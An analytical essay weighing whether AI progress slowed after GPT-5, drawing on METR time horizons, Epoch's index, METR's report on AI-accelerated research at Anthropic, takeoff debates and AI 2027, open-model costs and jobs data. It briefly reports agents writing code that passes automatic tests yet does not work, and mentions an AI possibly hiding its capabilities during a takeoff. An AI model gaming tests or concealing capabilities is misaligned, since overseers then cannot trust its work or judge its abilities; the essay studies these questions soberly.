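In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. GPT-5's figure went up, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as three hours, along with the figures for other landmark models. The last column of this table is calculated from Lee's rounded numbers.

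| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | under 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 3 months |

These figures put GPT-5 on a steeper trend than the seven-month one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027 because much of the recent gain had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been able to increase spending on it very quickly because they had started from so little.

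Critics of the claim that AI progress had stalled were right that GPT-5 was on trend, and they may have understated how fast the trend was. In *AI #129*, Mowshowitz had relayed Nikola Jurkovic's forecast that METR's curve would speed up. That forecast has proved much more accurate than Butler's announcement that the cycle was over.

### GPT-5's training compute and its score on a broader index

Evidence also supports Transformer's other reason, the size of the model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and for years companies had improved their models largely by using much more of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the technology, has found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. In an account Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that OpenAI chose to make a model that was cheaper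 to run instead of another giant one because it was short of chips.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, meaning by making models bigger, and that the attempt hadn't worked. But OpenAI didn't scale up GPT-5's training in the way its name implied, so its results don't show whether a bigger model would have been much better. They do show that OpenAI found a fair amount of improvement by other means.

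METR tests a narrow kind of work, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The differences between models' scores are meaningful, although the unit itself has no everyday meaning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3 and GPT-5 at 150, and finds that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

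GPT-5 looks a little less impressive on this index. In the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, the top score rose at a rate of under 12 points a year, somewhat below the recent trend but well above the pace before April 2024. Someone could have cited this as evidence of a slowdown in August 2025, but the pace then picked up. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, at 167. That is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year.

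The two measures roughly agree about the longer period, given how noisy both are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, which would mean nearly five doublings, or a horizon about 29 times as long. METR's 50% horizon grew 45-fold.

### What the measurements leave out

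METR's chart became less reliable in 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee reports that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

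In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to the chart. Its horizon was at least 16 hours, the most that METR thinks its tasks can reliably measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excited weekend on X that followed, when one enthusiast suggested that AI was taking off. The score can't show whether it was, because the result would look much the same if the true horizon were 17 hours or 70.

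Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate doesn't show that a model is reliable, and that performance on software tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence. He also pointed out that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader ECI. This counts against a sudden jump above the trend in the spring of 2026. It is also hard to reconcile with the belief that progress had stalled in 2025, since AI could stay near a rising trend only by continuing to improve.

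Other critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and quotes METR's list of ways they differ from real work. For example, a program must be able to score the answers, so the tasks seldom require judgement about what a good answer would be. The model doesn't have to deal with people or other AIs, and mistakes along the way rarely have serious consequences. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has found evidence for part of this complaint. In August 2025, Transformer reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote code that passed the automatic tests but needed further work before anyone could use it.

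These are good reasons not to read "three hours" literally, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If METR's people took three times as long over every task as an expert would, every model's horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. To undermine the claim that GPT-5 was on trend, a critic has to show that the error has been growing.

Naam tries to show this for 2026. In September and November OpenAI published figures on how often its AI succeeded at real tasks inside the company, and Google published similar ones. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world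 figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

That is the best evidence so far that the famous charts exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. But it covers only two companies and less than a year, and OpenAI's series starts in January 2026, too late to compare GPT-5 with the models before it. Researchers may also give their AI harder and vaguer jobs as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even if the AI were getting better quickly.

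METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report, published on 5 November. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and AI seldom did research entirely alone.

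METR listed several reasons for caution. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. Naam thinks much of the public gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's view of compute.

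Part of the disagreement comes from which models people count. Mowshowitz (as thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Altman had hinted at this gap between public and internal models after the GPT-5 launch, and Brundage had tried to explain it.

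Unlike GPT-5's time horizon, METR's report bears on Sacks's denial that a leading model was improving itself and leaving the others behind. If METR is right, self-improvement had begun in a modest form by late 2026, with people still directing the work. But METR studied only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show whether the company's rivals were speeding up just as much.

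## Whether close competition between models counts against a fast takeoff

Sacks ended his post, as reproduced at Marginal Revolution, by calling the competition between AI companies good news "that the Doomers did not expect". Anyone can check that claim, because people who worry about AI have argued publicly since 2008 about whether one project would leave the rest behind. Some thought it would, but others were worried about AI even though they expected something much closer to the competition Sacks saw in August 2025.

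### One project against everybody else

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hanson expected AI to arrive like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something human-like, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent. That might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

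Yudkowsky called a fast takeoff "FOOM" and expected it to be local, meaning that it would happen inside one project. "I do in fact expect a local FOOM," he wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued that one project could outrun the combined research of humanity, absurd as that sounds at first, because humanity pools its brainpower very badly. Most people aren't scientists. Scientists need decades of schooling, work only part of the day, and have to explain their ideas to each other in words, whereas an AI could copy a skill straight from one instance of itself to another.

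Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part on the World's side at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that Kasparov had been reading the other side's forum, which weakens the example. He argued that if people combine their efforts this poorly, a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective brainpower as civilisation devotes to the relevant problems.

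Sacks's opening sentences fairly summarize the fast takeoff story. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time, and recalls that such scenarios were "pretty common" a decade or two ago. But the story doesn't require this to have happened by 2025.

### Christiano's more crowded takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the main critic of Yudkowsky's picture among people who took the danger seriously. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration shared by many people was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group. People can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal.

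He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so progress should speed up in stages that outsiders can see. This is the best support for the assumption, in the strong version of Sacks's argument, that a leader's advantage should begin to show early. Astral Codex Ten explains that this gradual speedup also leads to a world in which many companies and governments compete and nobody is in control. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

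Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that any breakthrough has technical precursors but denied that the precursors must have a proportionate effect. For example, chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was exaggerating, but he meant that the world might look ordinary until very late. The lack of dramatic change in August 2025 would therefore do little to change the mind of someone who shares his view.

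Other people in the same circle described a balance of power years before Srinivasan did. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased a view whose supporters often cited Christiano. They doubted that a single project could out-invent everyone else combined. They expected growth to spread among many projects through trade and theft, leaving other AIs only slightly less powerful than the leader, and they expected coalitions to form against any front-runner. Most of this view, apart from the point about theft, would fit the argument in Sacks's post.

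None of these people thought a gradual takeoff would take a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski.

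### What *AI 2027* put on the calendar

The forecast closest in time to the post is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published four months earlier, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI helps, comparing how fast the company improves its algorithms with how fast it would do so without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half's progress in one week.

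| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | State of the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | not given | Other companies are 3–9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several rival models match or beat OpenBrain's older public model |
| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself |
| March 2027 | 4 | China has stolen that model |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | American rivals release models close to OpenBrain's of January |
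| August 2027 | 25 | China's leading company is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI that can do all the work of OpenBrain's best programmers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. That is a fast takeoff by almost any definition, yet companies overtake each other in the early chapters just as Sacks described. In late 2026, when its competitors seem to be catching up, OpenBrain pulls ahead again with a model ten times cheaper than its last.

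The dates were less firm than the title suggests. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, meaning they thought the event would probably come after 2027. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. In July 2025, a month before Sacks's post, the team updated its forecast, moving the median another year and a half later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published.

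Sacks's description fits Yudkowsky's old picture, about half fits *AI 2027* and hardly fits Christiano's view. In *AI 2027*, the leader improves itself and quickly reaches superintelligence, but the others stay within months of it. The scenario's takeoff was also set at least nineteen months after Sacks declared the narratives wrong.

### What each observation is worth

Sacks was right that no takeoff had happened and that the best models were similar in capability, but these two facts deserve very different weights. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference.

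Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the theory that one AI will run away from the others, and 80% to its rival, that many AIs will advance together. Suppose also that the runaway theory gave a takeoff only a 2% chance of happening by August 2025, and that the rival theory gave it no chance at all. August comes and nothing has happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the runaway theory is now

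(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.197

The theory's probability has fallen only from 20% to 19.7%, because a quiet 2025 is very weak evidence against a forecast for 2027. This is the same point as Mowshowitz's complaint about things that "haven't happened yet".

Any force Sacks's argument has comes from the clustering, which can lower the probability of the runaway theory far more, as the earlier calculation for the best version of his argument showed. If closely matched models in 2025 had a 30% chance under the runaway theory and an 80% chance under the rival theory, the same rule lowers the probability of the runaway theory from 20% to 8.6%.

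The conclusion then depends nearly entirely on the 30%. That figure might be about right for someone who had expected a small team with a secret insight to come from nowhere, since that person had no particular reason to expect five large companies to reach similar abilities in the same year. But *AI 2027* predicted that rivals would be a few months behind and would keep catching up, so 30% is much too low for anyone who held that view, and the clustering should hardly have changed their minds.

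Yudkowsky's prediction is less clear. He expected one AI to be ahead during a FOOM, but that doesn't tell us how far apart the leading projects should be a few years earlier. Someone who reads him as expecting a lone genius project should treat the close competition between models as strong evidence against his view.

### How near-equality can come before a takeoff

A simple formula illustrates how companies could be level a year or two before one of them pulls far ahead, but it is not a forecast.

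Let the leader's capability at time t be

C(t) = 1 / (T − t)

where T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Nothing real does that, so the formula has to break down before T, but it is a convenient stand-in for a takeoff. It describes growth in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability. In ordinary exponential growth, progress is proportional to capability itself. Here a better AI also makes the research go faster, which supplies the extra factor.

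Suppose a rival is always exactly three months behind the leader. With m months left until T, the leader's capability is 1/m and the rival's is 1/(m + 3), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (m + 3)/m.

| Months before T | Leader's capability divided by rival's |
|---|---|
| 36 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |

The leader is 8% better three years before the takeoff and 25% better one year before it. METR's margins of error in 2025 were too wide for anyone to reliably detect differences of that size. The gap becomes obvious only in the last few months, even though the rival is no further behind in time.

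A lag of three months is about right for 2025, at least between OpenAI and Anthropic on METR's measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, had a shorter time horizon than GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, had one about twice as long as GPT-5's. If we ignore the wide margins of error, Anthropic caught up between seven weeks and three and a half months after GPT-5's release.

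If a rival stays three months behind the leader, the ratio between their capabilities equals the leader's own improvement over the last three months. If the leader has doubled its capability in that time, the rival has half as much. Comparing the companies therefore provides no information about an approaching takeoff beyond what one could learn by checking whether the leader's progress is speeding up.

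The clustering is separate evidence about how far rivals lag behind the leader. Rivals could evidently keep up in 2025, and anyone who had thought the leading company would be able to hide or protect its advances should have taken that into account.

The formula shows only that near-equality between companies is compatible with a coming takeoff, and it is equally compatible with steady exponential growth. If capability doubles every seven months, a company three months behind its rival trails by a factor of about 1.35 for as long as the trend lasts. An observer in August 2025 could not have told whether a takeoff was coming or steady exponential growth would continue just from seeing two companies close together.

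### Copying, leaks and a shortage of chips

Rivals might stay three months behind the leader throughout a takeoff, because the forces that keep companies close together need not stop when AI starts doing the research. *AI 2027* describes several of these forces. OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Chinese spies send back information for years. In February 2027, a team steals the trained parameters of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours, which gives China an AI research assistant without having to develop it.

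The one step of reasoning Sacks spelled out is that leapfrogging shouldn't be possible once somebody achieves a rapid takeoff. This assumes that a runaway model is hard to copy. A rival that could steal the model would catch up within a day, and might pull ahead within a month if it also had a good idea of its own.

A shortage of computing power can slow even a very capable AI, which still needs chips to run the experiments it thinks of. In the story, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of its automated programmer in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. But algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, partly because OpenBrain has too few chips for experiments. A company with cleverer AI but no more chips than its competitors would find it hard to get far ahead of them.

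Competing AI companies stay close only while computing power is spread among them. In the scenario AI 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. White House officials draw up a plan to seize other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

A small lag could still matter enormously. At that point in the story, China is two months behind. When algorithmic progress is 10 to 25 times faster, two months is worth roughly 20 to 50 months at the old human pace. Defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless.

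Sacks treated two separate questions as one: how fast AI will improve and how many companies will have it. If five companies went through a takeoff together, he would have been right that power wouldn't concentrate in one company, but badly wrong that the situation didn't call for apocalyptic language.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

In his reply to Sacks, Mowshowitz did not say what evidence could count against a fast takeoff before it starts. The argument about closely matched models makes that question harder to answer, because someone who believes in a fast takeoff can expect models to be closely matched beforehand and interpret a widening lead as the start of the takeoff.

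Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the essay in November on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They mainly dispute the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, that AIs trained with current methods will end up with alien goals. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but none about earlier systems. In their analogy, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

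That argument is about what AIs will want, not about clustering. The essay discusses speed in one place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try, because there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies develop incrementally and that AIs will pass through a long middle stage, during which people can notice problems and fix them. They compare AIs at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Their reply depends on the middle stage lasting long enough for people to fix the problems, which is close to assuming a slow takeoff.

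One commenter on the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because there are good reasons to think the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because someone can make a logical argument and still be unable to say what the world would look like if it were wrong.

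The complaint has real force against Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. In his exchange with Christiano, he guaranteed that whatever form a fast takeoff took, somebody would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He expected the world economy to stay on trend until the end, and he thought an AI might hide how capable it was. Each of these claims is plausible by itself, but together they leave very little that someone in 2025 could have observed as evidence against his view.

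If closely matched models are equally likely whether or not a fast takeoff is coming, then so are unevenly matched ones. Someone who dismissed the clustering of models in 2025 for this reason can't cite one company's lead in 2026 as evidence of a fast takeoff.

Still, Yudkowsky once agreed to a test. Around the time of the exchange, Christiano challenged him to bet on almost anything, and they eventually found that they differed on how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at less than 4%. OpenAI's experimental model reached that standard in July 2025, three weeks before Sacks posted.

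On those numbers, the result was at least four times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. It provides little direct evidence about takeoff, because it is only one question and Christiano had said at the time that a gold medal could come well before AI had any massive economic effect. But it happened the same summer as the evidence Sacks cited, and it favors the opposite conclusion.

*AI 2027* is much easier to test because it gives numerical forecasts. If AI is doing most of the research at a leading company and the pace of improvement has barely changed a year or two later, the forecast is wrong about how the process works, regardless of how the company's rivals score on benchmarks. If the multiplier rises but much more slowly than in the scenario, the mechanism may be right and the takeoff slow.

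### What has happened since August 2025

Anthropic did stand out for part of 2026. Elon Musk wrote on 9 July that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI" and that nobody had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Ten months earlier he had said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Artificial Analysis, which compares models independently, ranked three Anthropic models highest and described Musk's new Grok 4.5 as the best of the others.

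Sacks had written that the situation could change, so a few months with a clear leader don't refute him. They do show that the clustering of models in August 2025 was weak evidence of what would come later. Companies were still overtaking each other more than a year after his post. In September, GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI at the front of Epoch AI's index. On this point, his description has held up well.

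Released models had become a worse guide to which company was ahead, though, partly because the government now influenced release dates. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, then had to restrict access to them worldwide because the Trump administration imposed export controls after reports that suspected Chinese hackers had got into Mythos. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of its newest model for a federal review of up to 30 days. A company can therefore look a month behind for reasons unrelated to its research.

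Sacks was comparing products on sale, but companies may also keep their best models to themselves. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still hasn't released its January model in May 2027, by which time it has a much stronger one in-house and AI is already doing most of its research. An outsider in that story who compared the products on sale could easily have concluded that the industry was competitive and no fast takeoff was under way.

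The more useful evidence therefore comes from inside the companies. METR's report on Anthropic, described in the last section, estimated that the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 by about the end of that year, before its next model raises it to 3. So METR's estimate puts Anthropic roughly on the schedule of *AI 2027*, which was supposed to have been proved wrong.

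The match is looser than it looks. The multiplier in the story covers only algorithms, which the story assumes account for about half of AI progress, whereas METR was estimating the overall pace on well-defined tasks. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough to be consistent with AI giving only a useful boost. And AI models made only tiny gains in METR's experiment with the training contest, which is hard to reconcile with AI being close to running a research programme alone.

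Christiano's argument should also lead us to expect a factor of two at this stage, since AI that is mediocre at improving AI would speed things up somewhat before any AI is great at it. His view and *AI 2027* differ on how long the mediocre stage lasts. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 3 to 25 between January and August 2027. If the actual multiplier is still around 3 at the end of that year, the takeoff will not have happened on the scenario's schedule, and Sacks will have much better evidence than he had in August 2025.

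## Whether the claims about open models, jobs and human direction held up

The rest of Sacks's post could turn out wrong even if no takeoff comes. He also made claims about prices, products and jobs, which are easier to check because most are in the present tense.

### Open models

Sacks credited open models with "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost", but there is no agreed way to express capability as a percentage. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150. Dividing these scores would give GPT-4 84% of GPT-5's capability, which is within Sacks's range, yet few people in August 2025 would have accepted GPT-4 as a near-substitute. The index can be used to compare differences between scores but not their ratios, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. METR's time horizons for the same two models are 4 minutes and 3 hours, which would make GPT-4 about 2% as capable.

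Sacks's general point about open models was well supported when he wrote. By Epoch AI's later scoring, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scored 145.8, about four points below GPT-5 and slightly above Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4.1. The larger of OpenAI's newly released open models, which Sacks praised, scored 140.8. Researchers tend to measure how many months open models are behind, and in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best ones trailed the frontier by three months on average.

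Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average gap in scores was eight index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger: open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

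Converting a four-month lag into a percentage requires knowing how fast the leading models are improving. Suppose an open model is four months behind on METR's time-horizon measure. If time horizons double every seven months, it has about 67% of the leader's horizon (2^(−4/7)). If they double every four months, it has 50%. So open models could stay four months behind while the difference in capability grows.

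The lag in months can also be short when the best closed model is far ahead. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that this matched GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier, but that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Because the lag is measured from the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, it would have been 3.4 months even if Fable 5 had scored 80.

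The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, looked only at skills useful for cyberattacks. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

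A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October, puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Open models may have fallen further behind because they had not yet matched the large jumps that two closed models made in April, or the estimates may differ only because the two organisations used different tests.

### What an open model costs

Prices per word of output are misleading because some models use many more words than others to do the same job. The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks is a better comparison. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives July 2026 figures for four models, all run at their highest reasoning setting, on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful work.

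| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51 | $0.47 |

According to the figures in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, GLM-5.2 had 85% of Fable 5's score (51 ÷ 60) at 17% of the cost (0.47 ÷ 2.75). Both numbers fall within Sacks's ranges. But compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point less than Fable 5, GLM-5.2 had 86% of the score at 45% of the cost. Kimi K3 scored nearly as high as Sol and cost nearly as much.

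The 85% also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose one model solves 90 out of 100 tasks and another solves 80, so the weaker model's score is 89% of the stronger one's. If the testers remove 70 easy tasks that both models solved, the scores become 20 and 10, and the weaker model's share falls to 50%.

Relative costs varied even more in other comparisons. AISI compared costs on tasks that an open model and an older closed model of similar ability both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, or 40% as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 2% as much. These figures use advertised prices. DeepSeek's relative cost was much lower than Sacks claimed for open models.

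But open models have less of a price advantage over the small, cheap models that closed companies also sell. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

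Sacks's ratio is therefore a fair rule of thumb for customers who would otherwise buy the most expensive closed model, but a poor one for those who compare prices.

### Kimi K3 and Sacks's reaction

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models announced up to then. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the parts of a web page that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that it was "not the bargain" people expected from Chinese companies, with a price closer to that of Anthropic's mid-range models. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it has since released them under a custom licence.

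Kimi K3 fits Sacks's forecast that open models would play a major role. It also shows that the capabilities a model lacks can matter more than its overall score suggests. It had 95% of Fable 5's score on the general index, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the attack once in ten attempts.

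Sacks responded to the model on X the next day, writing "This is concerning," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He noted that a Chinese model had taken first place in the front-end coding test for the first time, and blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for the government to approve models before release.

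His alarm is partly consistent with the earlier post, because the competition he praised in August 2025 was among American companies. But he also valued that competition because it spread power. That reason for welcoming a fifth American competitor also applies, at least partly, to a Chinese one whose model anyone can download. Sacks evidently cares who the competitors are as well as how many there are.

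### Did models specialise?

Sacks wrote that models were becoming "increasingly specialized in personality, modes, coding and math". The outcry over GPT-4o that same week supported him on personality. His claim about abilities was weaker, even then. GPT-5 led both Epoch's broad index and METR's measure of software work when it came out, which one would not expect if the best models were specializing in narrower areas.

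General models have continued to lead in many fields at once. In July 2026 Fable 5 came first, GPT-5.6 Sol second and Kimi K3 third on Artificial Analysis's general index. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the same order on a separate ranking of tasks from finance, healthcare, law and other large industries. Even models named for a speciality are generalists. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, scores 155.9 on Epoch AI's broad index, almost the same as GPT-5.4, which was released a month later and scores 156.1.

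This general pattern varies by task. Kimi K3 beat every other model at front-end coding and at automating work across business software, but it was far behind at hacking. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing a model for one job.

Sacks was right that no model had become all-knowing. He also described a trend towards specialisation, but the evidence looks more like several general models with somewhat different strengths. A model that is slightly better than the others at nearly everything would fit the narrative he rejected better than a set of specialists would.

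### Jobs

When Sacks called "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" overhyped, there was little good data either way. Lichtenberg cited the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which reported that layoffs were up 140% in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". Those figures covered a single month, and "technological updates" can include much besides AI.

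Better evidence appeared before the end of August. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), at Stanford, found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same occupations. They called the young workers "canaries in the coal mine", meaning an early warning.

A year after their original study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen extended it to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

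The sample showed no sign of mass job loss. Employment rose by about 6% overall, and by 4% even in the most exposed group.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as that of their peers in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, just before Sacks posted. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

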